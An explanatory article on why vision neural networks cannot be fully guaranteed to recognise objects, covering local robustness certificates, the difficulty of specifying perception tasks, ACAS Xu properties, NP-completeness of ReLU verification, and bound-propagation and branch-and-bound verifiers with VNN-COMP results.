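# Why a vision model cannot be guaranteed to recognise things in every light or under attack

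## What would a guarantee about a vision model say?

A vision model is a computer program that takes in an image and outputs a description of what the image shows. Nearly all vision models today are neural networks, which are trained rather than programmed with hand-written rules. Training adjusts thousands or millions of internal numbers until the network's outputs fit a large set of labelled example images. Driver-assistance systems, drones and medical scanners use vision models, and often a second program uses the description to decide what to do next. Where a mistake could kill someone, engineers and regulators would like a guarantee that the description is right. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, tries to supply such guarantees by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Whether such a proof is possible for a vision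 model depends first on what one tries to prove.

### From the camera to the brake

One example is a car that has a forward-facing camera and must brake for a red light or a car in front. The camera's sensor turns light into a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for red, green and blue. A neural network, the perception layer, turns those numbers into symbols such as "red light" and "car in front", usually with a probability attached to each. A symbolic reasoner then applies explicit logical rules to the symbols to derive an action, and the brakes carry it out.

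Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, built a system of this type on real dashcam footage. It has two rules:

red light or car in front ⇒ brake

accelerate ⇔ not brake

In their version, a second network receives the same frame and proposes to brake or accelerate, and the rules check that proposal against the symbols. Each frame measures 320 by 240 pixels, which makes 230,400 numbers. A person can check the two rules in a minute, but nobody can check by reading how the first network turns those numbers into the words "red light". If that network misses both the light and the car, the rules give no reason to brake.

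### What a network computes

A neural network is a function that uses a fixed calculation to turn each list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. It consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The most important activation function in verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Without this bend at zero, each output would be a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, however many layers the network had.

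Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. Three ReLU units suffice to compute the larger of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

For the input (3, 5) the units yield 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. Bollig then keeps the same wiring but uses untidy weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, like those that training produces. The new network returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These results are all within two per cent of the maximum, so anyone who tried only those inputs would miss that the network returns 0.07 for (−3, −2), where the maximum is −2. No input can bring the output below 0.07, because a ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, and the last layer multiplies the three units' outputs by positive weights and adds 0.07. This argument is a small proof, since it establishes a fact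 about infinitely many inputs without trying any of them.

Image networks work the same way at a larger scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verification tools. The test problems include an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

A classifier scores each possible label and answers with the one that scores highest. A detector also has to locate objects. *Detection as Regression* (2020) describes its output as a list of variable length, in which each entry consists of a box drawn around an object and a label for it. A classifier can only give a wrong label, whereas a detector can miss an object or report one that is not there. *DetectorGuard* (2021) points out how easily one of these detector errors can be reduced by increasing the other, since a detector that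 reported every possible box would miss nothing but would also report a great many false boxes. The car would fail to brake for an object the detector missed, and would brake unnecessarily for one it falsely reported.

An unchanged answer is also harder to define for a detector, since a box may shift by a pixel without harm. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), which deals with finding runways from an approaching aircraft, therefore requires only that the predicted box overlap enough with the true one. It measures overlap as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and sets the threshold at 0.5. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) use another definition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, which requires that at least one box still predict the same object with sufficient confidence.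 A detector could meet that condition while also reporting any number of objects that aren't there.

Most proofs concern classifiers, where "the same label" has an obvious meaning. The red-light network of Manginas and colleagues is also a classifier, though they call it an object detector. It outputs two yes-or-no labels for the whole frame and draws no boxes around objects.

### Local robustness

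The property that researchers most often try to prove is that small changes to an image leave its label alone. For one given image x, *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) writes it in essentially this form:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: label(x′) = label(x)

Here x′ is an altered version of the image x, ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance allowed. The perturbation set of x is all the x′ within that distance. The property is called local robustness, and a proof of it for one image and one perturbation set is called a certificate.

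Which changes the guarantee covers then depends on how one measures distance. The ℓ∞ distance (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cameras commonly store each value as one of 256 grey levels, from 0 to 255. From here on, values are on a scale from 0 to 1, so one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004. Brightening all 230,400 values of a dashcam frame by one grey level gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1/255 and an ℓ2 distance of 480/255, or about 1.9. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 makes both distances 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 therefore allows the faint brightening but not the single bright dot, while an ℓ2 limit of 1 allows the dot but not the brightening. Unless a passage names another distance, ε means the ℓ∞ limit.

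A guarantee needs to state the scale of ε because authors use different ones. Kaulen and colleagues list a traffic-sign problem with ε running from 1 to 15, which makes sense only as a count of grey levels; on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest is about 0.06. Another of their image problems uses ε = 1/255, which is one grey level. Even if each value in a dashcam frame can only go down one level, stay the same or go up one, the number of possible frames has nearly 110,000 digits, so nobody can establish local robustness by trying them all.

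The formula also requires only that the label stay the same, not that it be right. A network that calls a red light green in one image and in every image nearby satisfies it. So *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) puts the true label on the right-hand side, and Manginas and colleagues state the property only for images that the network classifies correctly. The formula also covers only one image. A designer would like global robustness, the corresponding property for every possible input, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the tools for it do not scale to networks of the size that local verifiers handle. Researchers instead check local robustness around a sample of test images and treat the result as an estimate. A car on the road constantly encounters new images, which the certificates for the test images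 do not cover.

### Test score, statistical bound, proof

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is a test score, the share of labelled test images that the network gets right. The two dashcam networks of Manginas and colleagues scored 97.2 and 96.3 per cent. Those scores describe performance on one set of frames, and the researchers had kept only frames in which the car's behaviour already agreed with the rules.

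A statistical bound goes further and limits the error rate on images that nobody has tested. The test set held about 629 frames. If they were independent random draws from all the frames the car will ever meet, then by a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) the true error rate would, with 95 per cent confidence, be at most √(ln 20 / (2 × 629)), or 4.9 percentage points, above the observed one. For the network with 2.8 per cent errors, that gives a ceiling of about 7.7 per cent. But the frames were sampled every two seconds from 22 videos, and neighbouring frames of one video are not independent. The ceiling would also mean little in a town or a season that the videos do not contain. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, raises the same objections to probabilistic guarantees in general: they rest on assumptions about which inputs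 will occur, they can miss rare events, and they are brittle under distribution shift, when conditions of use differ from those of the data. Nor does the bound cover attacks, because an attacker does not pick images at random.

A proof needs no assumption about how often an input occurs. If a certificate covers a perturbation set, then no image in the set changes the label, however rare it is and however hard an adversary looks for it. The certificate does not cover images outside the set. The workshop participants add that such proofs become very hard to obtain as systems grow, and that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on an image's meaning, because these typically have no mathematical form. The problem is also usually stated, as in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), for a theoretical network that calculates with exact real numbers, whereas the chip in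 the car rounds its calculations.

### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a given network has a given property. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as a function that returns 1 if it proves local robustness, −1 if it finds a counterexample (an altered image within the limit that gets another label), and 0 if it reaches no conclusion. The scoring rules in Ladner and colleagues reflect the same division. A tool gets ten points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets none for "unknown" or for running out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

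The penalty is heavy because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody can check a "proved" that comes without a proof this way. Soundness is therefore important. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, while a complete verifier proves every true property, given enough time. A verifier can be either one without the other. For example, a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless.

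Incompleteness usually comes from approximation. Suppose the score for "red light" beats its nearest rival by at least 0.2 across a whole perturbation set, so the label never changes. A complete method would calculate this minimum margin exactly and prove the label safe. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) explains that an incomplete method instead computes a lower bound on the minimum, which takes less computation. A bound of 0.1 would still prove the label safe, but a bound of −0.1 would be inconclusive, because the true minimum could be above or below zero.

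Some verifiers are both sound and complete. The developers of PyRAT, a French tool in the contest, describe it as sound, and as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time". But *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* observes that complete methods often cannot settle hard properties within a reasonable computing budget. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and reports "high-confidence but unsound" results. Under the stricter of two ways of checking in 2025, it gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with seven for the other six tools combined. The contest now includes a set of problems in which every property is false and the counterexamples are deliberately hard to find, so a tool that answers "proved" on any of them very probably has a bug.

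### Wrong, or not proved right

A counterexample shows that a network errs if its label for the original image was correct. A result of "unknown" means only that one tool did not reach an answer in the time it had. Suppose a verifier examines 100 test images, proves local robustness for 60, finds counterexamples for 25 and returns "unknown" for 15. The verified robustness is then 60 per cent, but the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 60 to 75 per cent.

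Researchers sometimes deliberately collect undecided cases. Ladner and colleagues describe how images were selected at ε = 1/255 for two small image networks in the contest. The selection excluded every image for which a strong attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and every image that a simple verifier could easily prove robust. At that point, the remaining images had no known counterexample and no proof of robustness.

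The dashcam system shows how much the two claims can differ. Manginas and colleagues used a fast, sound but incomplete method to prove that altered frames would still satisfy the braking rules. They succeeded for 96.82 per cent of the test frames at ε = 0.00001 and for none at ε = 0.001. On the scale from 0 to 1, the larger ε is about a quarter of one grey level, so a camera that stores images in 256 grey levels could not record such a small change. Because the method is incomplete, the system may still satisfy the rules on frames for which no proof was found.

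All these cases had a formula to prove, but a verifier cannot be run on the claim "the network recognises every pedestrian", because nobody has written that claim in a form that a verifier could take as input.

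## Why can nobody write down what a pedestrian looks like in every light?

Engineers can write down what a network should do when its inputs are physical quantities. The standard example is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table with an entry for each combination of sensor measurements. The table was more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft hardware, so they trained neural networks to replace it in less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues therefore tried to prove in *Reluplex* (2017) that the networks give sensible advice.

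### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu uses seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. The developers allowed the last two only a few fixed values and trained one network for each combination, 45 in all, so each network takes only the other five quantities as input. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right, or a strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

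Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The first concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself, and has roughly this form, with a fixed number in place of each letter:

distance ≥ a and own speed ≥ b and intruder speed ≤ c ⇒ score(clear of conflict) ≤ d

Their verifier proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. Two more properties require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead in certain situations. The verifier proved both for all 42 networks the researchers tried them on.

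The verifier also found violations. One property requires that when the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network either repeats that advice or answers "clear of conflict". The verifier found an input for which the network did neither. The old table gave different advice for that input, so the researchers had an independent reference for judging the network, and they planned to retrain it. Another property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but their behaviour was acceptable because they strongly favour repeating their last advice, so the mistake was in the property. People decide what a specification should require, and a proof can't show that they decided correctly.

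The ten properties place definite requirements on the advice, though they don't determine the right advice for every encounter. Verification researchers still use them. Kaulen and colleagues list 186 ACAS Xu problems in the 2025 contest, each with a limit of 116 seconds. A verifier can check these properties because distance and speed are themselves inputs to the network.

### A definition would already be a recogniser

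A property for a pedestrian detector could have the same form:

image x shows a pedestrian ⇒ label(x) = "pedestrian"

The right-hand side is easy to write, but the left-hand side has to be a condition on pixel values, because the verifier has no other description of the scene. In ACAS Xu, the distance input always means distance, whereas a pixel has no fixed meaning. The same pixel may show a coat in one frame and wet road in the next, and its value depends on the light as well as on the object. The condition would have to include every array of numbers that a camera could record from a man in a dark raincoat at dusk, a child half hidden by a parked van, or a woman walking in front of a low sun. It would also have to exclude every array that shows only a lamp post.

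Nobody has found a condition that identifies a pedestrian in every light. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and list formal specification among five main challenges for the field. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues call writing a specification for a task that mimics human perception "very hard, if not impossible", but they do not prove that it is impossible.

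A definition of a pedestrian that a verifier could use would itself be a pedestrian recogniser, so there is good reason to expect it to be hard to write. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that current verifiers need properties written in a fairly simple logical language, such as formulas of ordinary arithmetic. If someone wrote "shows a pedestrian" as such a formula, a computer could evaluate it on each camera frame, and the car could use the answer to decide whether to brake. Bollig similarly argues that if people could write down the difference between dogs and cats, they probably wouldn't need a neural network to tell them apart.

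Many ordinary programs don't have this problem. A sorting program is correct if its output contains the same items as its input, in ascending order. This specification is complete, and it is much simpler than most sorting programs because checking that a list is in order is easier than putting it in order. When a program answers a yes-or-no question about an image, its output has no comparable property to check. A complete specification would have to determine the correct answer for every image, which is the task the program is meant to perform.

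A definition could be useful even if it ran too slowly for a car or relied on information the car lacks, such as the exact position of everyone in the street. But it would have to settle cases people disagree about, including a life-size figure on a poster, a reflection in a shop window, and three dark pixels at the far end of a road.

### No classifier is robust at every image

A classifier is globally robust if a small change never alters the label of any image. No classifier that uses two or more labels can have this property, so requiring global robustness can't replace defining what a pedestrian looks like in every light.

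Take an image a that the classifier labels "pedestrian" and an image b that it labels "no pedestrian". Choose any ε above zero, however small, and a whole number k that is at least 1/ε. Then blend a into b in k equal steps:

xⱼ = a + (j/k)(b − a), for j = 0, 1, …, k

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so each step changes any pixel by at most 1/k, which is at most ε. The first image in the sequence has the label "pedestrian" and the last one does not, so the label must change at some step. The images just before and after that step are within ε of each other and have different labels. The classifier is therefore not locally robust at either image.

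The proof assumes nothing about neural networks, so it also applies to a perfect recogniser or a person. As the pedestrian fades into an empty street, anyone labelling the images has to stop saying "pedestrian" at some point. The proof also works for images stored in 256 grey levels. If each pixel moves one level at a time from its value in a to its value in b, the sequence takes at most 255 steps, and the label changes at one of them. For an ε below one grey level, the property does hold for stored images, but only because no other stored image is that close.

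One way around the proof is to require stable scores instead of stable labels. Katz and colleagues call a network globally robust if, whenever two inputs are close, each of its scores for one is close to the same score for the other. A network can satisfy this because its score for "pedestrian" can change gradually from 0.51 to 0.49. But a car that brakes only when the score is above 0.5 would still brake for one image and drive on for the other. Proving global robustness also takes a lot of computation, because the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network together over the whole range of inputs. Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

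Another way is to require robustness only at images that clearly show a pedestrian or clearly show none. This excludes the faded images near the switch. But nobody knows how to write "clearly shows a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels either.

### How much a test set covers

That leaves local robustness around a sample of images, and the sample can be very small. The traffic-sign problems that Kaulen and colleagues list come from 43 kinds of German road sign. For each of three networks, the designers picked three test images at random and combined each with five values of ε. The resulting 45 problems involve at most nine images.

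A larger test set would still cover a tiny share of all possible images, as a small example shows. A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 256 values, so the number of possible images is

256¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10²⁴⁶⁶

At ε = 1/255, each pixel has at most three possible values, so the perturbation set of one image contains at most

3¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁴⁸⁹

images. Suppose that a test set has 10,000 images, that a verifier finds a certificate for every one of them, and that no two perturbation sets overlap. The certificates together then cover at most about 10⁴⁹³ images, or a fraction of 10⁻¹⁹⁷³ of the total. Raising ε to eight grey levels gives each pixel up to 17 possible values and each perturbation set up to about 10¹²⁶⁰ images, but the fraction is still only about 10⁻¹²⁰². To cover every image at one grey level would take at least 10¹⁹⁷⁷ certificates, and by the argument above some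 of those cannot exist.

These fractions are a poor measure of safety on a road, because almost all of the 10²⁴⁶⁶ images look like the static on an untuned television, and no camera will ever record them. The relevant figure is the share of realistic images covered, which nobody knows because nobody can define the set of realistic images well enough to count them. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues give a related reason why formal verification of perception has made so little progress, which is that nobody can formally specify the distribution of possible inputs.

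The share may be low. If a cloud moves away from the sun and every pixel brightens by two grey levels, the new frame is outside the old frame's one-level perturbation set. Only a certificate around another image could cover it, and a test set rarely contains an image close enough.

### Specifying part of the task

A partial specification is a requirement that a correct network must meet, and it can be written without defining a pedestrian. Seshia, Desai and colleagues list several types. An input-output relation requires that every input meeting one condition produce an output meeting another, which is the form of the ACAS Xu properties. Monotonicity requires that the output never move in the wrong direction as an input rises. For example, if two loan applicants differ only in income, a network that approves the poorer one should also approve the richer one. Semantic invariance requires the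 same output for every input within a defined group. A network that reports whether an image contains a car, for instance, might have to give the same answer when the car is moved or resized.

Invariance suits images best, because a program can shift or darken an image without identifying what is in it. But invariance alone is as weak as local robustness, because both only compare labels with one another. A network that labelled every image "no pedestrian" would satisfy every invariance, so a useful specification must also give the correct label for at least some images.

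An invariance can also be too strong. One example is the rule that darkening every pixel by one grey level, except those already black, never changes an image's label. Repeating this at most 255 times turns any image completely black. A frame with a pedestrian and a frame of an empty street would therefore become the same black frame, and all three would need the same label. A workable rule has to start from particular images and limit how far they may be darkened. Someone has to choose that limit by judging when a pedestrian is no longer visible.

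Seshia, Desai and colleagues also propose describing the scene instead of the pixels. Let s be a description of a scene, including the people, cars and other features in it, and let R be a procedure that renders the description as an image. The network f should then give similar outputs for similar scenes:

s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

This brings back meaningful quantities, such as the distance to a pedestrian or the height of the sun. Girard-Satabin and colleagues similarly propose building specifications from simulators, which developers already use to train perception systems. A simulator records where it places each pedestrian, so the correct label is known without analysing pixels. The resulting proof covers only images that the renderer can produce, even if the renderer is a trained generative model. If real fog scatters headlights in a way that the renderer leaves out, the proof does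 not apply to a real foggy night.

### Labels and other networks as stand-ins

In practice, labelled images serve as most of the specification. A person decides whether each image shows a pedestrian, and this decision sets the correct output for that image. A certificate then extends the decision to the images in a small perturbation set, which is reasonable as long as the changes are too small to alter what a person sees. For all other images, the labels do not define a correct output to prove. Labels can also be wrong, and a proof based on a wrong label will certify the wrong output as correct.

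Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest that testing a component may not require an exact specification. A "likely" specification, which a program infers from examples of behaviour, could be enough, because testers can use it to find suspicious outputs. A proof based on it would be only as reliable as the inference.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* proposes using a second network as the specification. Developers train this "specification network" to recognise the relevant concept, then define properties in terms of its output. For instance, they could require the perception layer to detect a pedestrian whenever the specification network does. A verifier can check this because both networks consist of arithmetic, but it proves only that they agree in the required way. If both miss a pedestrian in glare, perhaps because both were trained on daytime photographs without glare,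 the property holds even though the car does not brake.

*Science of Safe AI* suggests a more recent version of this idea. With models that process both text and images, developers could state requirements on images in ordinary language that a safety engineer could read and discuss. But a trained model would still decide whether an image meets the requirement, and it could make the same sort of mistakes as the perception layer.

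### Specifying the car instead

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry also question whether the network needs a specification of its own. They recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system, which is often easier. For a car with automatic emergency braking, Seshia, Desai and colleagues write the requirement as

G [car moving ⇒ distance(car, obstacle) > Δ]

where G means "at all times" and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula contains no pixels and no definition of a pedestrian, and like the ACAS Xu properties it uses physical quantities. It also helps to separate serious errors from harmless ones, since failing to detect a person on a distant pavement matters less than failing to detect one in front of the car.

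The difficulty returns when someone tries to prove the formula. Whether the car keeps its distance depends on whether the network detects the obstacle, so the proof has to account for the network. For large systems, engineers usually prove that each component meets its own specification and then combine the results, but the perception layer has no specification to meet. Seshia and colleagues have worked backwards from the requirement on the car to constraints on the network's inputs. They describe those constraints as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification for the network.

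## Why is robustness hard to prove even around one image?

Local robustness around one image can be specified without defining a pedestrian, so a verifier can take it as input. The perturbation set contains far too many images to try one by one, so the verifier has to reason about all of them together. It can do this exactly for ReLU networks, but the computation time can double with every unit that might be active for some of the images and inactive for others.

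### Two cases for every undecided unit

A ReLU unit has two modes, passing its sum on or outputting zero. If every unit's mode is fixed, each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A computer can then quickly find the correct label's smallest lead over its rivals by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints.

Some units stay in one mode across the whole perturbation set. For example, a unit whose sum always lies between 0.2 and 0.9 passes it on every time. If the sum can lie between −0.3 and 0.4, the unit is undecided, and an exact method has to consider both modes. With k undecided units there are 2ᵏ combinations, so fifty units give about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, which would take about 36 years to check at a million per second.

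Many of these combinations may be impossible. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), for instance, can never both pass on a positive number. For a single layer of n units with d inputs, geometry limits the number of combinations to

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. The collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu have five inputs and 50 units in their first layer, so at most 2.4 million combinations can occur there. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. For a layer of 50 units the formula then gives the full 2⁵⁰, so it rules nothing out.

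This is one reason why ACAS Xu has become easy to verify while image networks remain hard. Kaulen and colleagues report that three of the seven tools in the 2025 verification contest settled every ACAS Xu problem within the time limit. Those problems include the four networks on which Katz and colleagues' verifier ran out of time in 2017 while trying to prove their first property.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

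Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property, so the difficulty is not specific to their verifier. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, in this case an input that violates the property. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

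The proof turns logic puzzles called 3-SAT problems into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "a or b or not c". Solving it means finding out whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes every clause true. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of contest problems that encode such puzzles in networks with one hidden layer. A puzzle with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs.

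A network of that size can work as follows. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. In the clause "a or b or not c", the number of true parts is s = a + b + (1 − c). ReLU(1 − s) is then 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. With one such unit for each clause, the first output is

y₁ = 1 − [ReLU(1 − s₁) + ReLU(1 − s₂) + … ]

and it equals 1 only if every clause is true. But a network input can also be a fraction. Setting every variable to 0.5 gives s = 1.5 for every clause, which would make any puzzle look solved. The second output detects such cheating, by adding up this expression for every variable x:

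ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

The expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that could quickly answer every question of this type could also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular traffic-light network is hard to verify. Three tools in the contest settled all 100 puzzle networks, which had up to 100 variables. A fourth, PyRAT, found solutions for all 50 puzzles that had one, but it proved only nine of the other 50 unsolvable. A solution is short and easy to check once found, but a proof that none exists has to rule out every assignment. Proving robustness involves the same imbalance, because one misclassified alteration of the image is enough to refute it.

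### Ranges instead of cases

Verifiers avoid most of the cases by calculating with ranges. Bound propagation starts with the range of each pixel and computes, layer by layer, a range that is sure to contain every value a unit can take. The simplest version, interval analysis, treats each range separately. A small network with one input shows both its speed and its weakness:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

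Since x lies in [−1, 1], so does −x, and ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1]. Adding the two ranges puts y in [0, 2]. But the network computes the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. To reach 2, x would have to be 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second. Interval analysis allows this because it tracks only the range of each unit, not the fact that both units receive the same x. The verifier would therefore return "unknown" for the property y ≤ 1.5, although the property is true.

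Splitting on the sign of x gives the exact range of y. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs a value in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs a value in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover every x, but they take two calculations instead of one.

Both the error and the number of cases can grow quickly with depth. Suppose each layer doubles the absolute value and subtracts 1:

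g(x) = 2[ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)] − 1

This maps the range from −1 to 1 onto itself, so the true maximum stays at 1 however many layers are stacked. Interval analysis gives an upper bound of 3 after one layer, 7 after two and 2,047 after ten. The ten layers contain only 20 ReLU units, but they compute a function with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 straight pieces, and an exact method that goes through the pieces one at a time has to consider them all.

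*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that choosing a better network does not entirely remove the weakness. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The limit is stronger for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, spaced 2 apart, on which interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust at that radius. A robust classifier for these points does exist, because the regions around them do not overlap. Training a network to suit interval analysis can help a great deal in practice, but only within these limits.

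### Straight lines around the bend

Linear relaxation keeps some of the information that intervals throw away. Instead of a lowest and a highest number, it gives each unit a lower and an upper straight line. If the sum z of an undecided unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope a from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and the lower one passes below its bend.

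For the absolute-value network, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and (1 − x)/2 for the second. Adding them cancels x and leaves 1. If both lower lines use the same slope a, x cancels again and leaves 0. Linear relaxation therefore gives [0, 1] without splitting. But using slope 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second would loosen the lower bound to −1.

It does not always work this well. Consider a network that cuts off x below 0 and above 0.5:

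y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1

The true maximum of y is 0.5. Interval analysis gives 1, because it combines the highest value of the first unit with the lowest value of the second. Linear relaxation uses the upper line (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and a lower line a(x − 0.5) for the second. The best slope is a = 1/2, which gives a bound of 0.75 for every x. So neither method could prove that y ≤ 0.6, even though it is true.

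More computing time helps little as long as the method describes each unit separately. A convex relaxation replaces the units' possible values with a larger region without dents or holes, which makes minimising over it much easier. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that a large family of existing verifiers were versions of one such relaxation. They then solved the tightest version exactly for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solution did little to close the gap between the robustness that existing verifiers could prove and the robustness that remained under attack.

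The barrier does not apply to methods that describe several units together. In the network that cuts off x, the two units always satisfy

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5

Adding this inequality to the relaxation proves the true maximum immediately. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane because it cuts impossible combinations out of the relaxed region. However, a large network has an enormous number of groups of units, and a verifier has to find the ones that yield useful inequalities.

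### Splitting only where the bounds fail

Branch and bound combines quick bounds with the exact method. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole perturbation set and stops if that bound proves the property. Otherwise it picks an undecided unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's sum is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. It computes new bounds for each case and splits again wherever they are still too loose. If a search finds a counterexample along the way, the property is false.

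The network that cuts off x needs one split. If x is at most 0, both units output 0 and so does the network. If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs at least x − 0.5, so y is at most 0.5. The second unit is still undecided in this half, but the verifier doesn't need to split it because the bound is already good enough.

Stopping early saves far more computation in larger problems. With 20 undecided units, there are up to 1,048,576 combinations of modes. If a bound settles a branch after three splits, the verifier can skip up to 131,072 of them. If the bounds stay loose until every unit is decided, branch and bound has to check every combination and compute all the intermediate bounds as well. The method is complete because the bounds can be made exact once every unit is decided, so it will reach an answer given enough time, but that may take very long.

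Verifiers can also split the range of an input instead of the mode of a unit. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, but halving the range of one value in an image with 3,072 values usually changes the problem little. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks. Another tool, NeuralSAT, borrows a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. When it finds that a combination of modes is impossible, it records the reason so that it can avoid the same dead end in other branches.

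### What the best verifier could settle in 2025

α,β-CROWN, a verifier whose team is based at the University of Illinois, won the 2025 contest and, according to *Clip-and-Verify* by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, every contest since 2021. It runs on a graphics processor, so it can compute linear bounds for many subproblems at once. The α in its name refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which it adjusts step by step to tighten the bounds, and the β refers to how it includes the constraints from each split. It also adds cutting planes. For smaller networks, it can instead state the problem exactly, with a zero-or-one variable for the mode of each undecided unit, and pass it to a general-purpose solver.

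Clip-and-Verify, added for 2025, removes parts of a subproblem that need no further checking and tightens the ranges in the rest. The team reports in Kaulen and colleagues that it more than halved the problem size and running time on some proofs that a network keeps a control system stable. The organisers say the best tools are converging on this combination of linear bounds, branch and bound and graphics processors.

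The contest's vision problems show roughly what the method can handle. The last three columns show results for α,β-CROWN alone.

| Problem set | Parameters | Allowed change | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | ε = 1/255 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | One pixel to all pixels | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor camera | 466,000–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 94 | 5 | 1 |
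| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 1 to 15 grey levels | 0 | 43 | 2 |

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence the others. These calculations involve products and exponentials as well as ReLU units, so a verifier needs further relaxations for them. The designers of the transformer problems kept the two networks shallow and narrow to make them easier to verify. The networks classify photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten categories and get only about 60 per cent right. The designers left out nearly all images that a strong attack or a simple verifier could decide, so the best verifier's 125 proofs are not an estimate of robustness on ordinary test images. They show that it could settle many cases that a simple verifier could not, though 75 cases remained open after 100 seconds each. The runner-up, PyRAT, proved 83.

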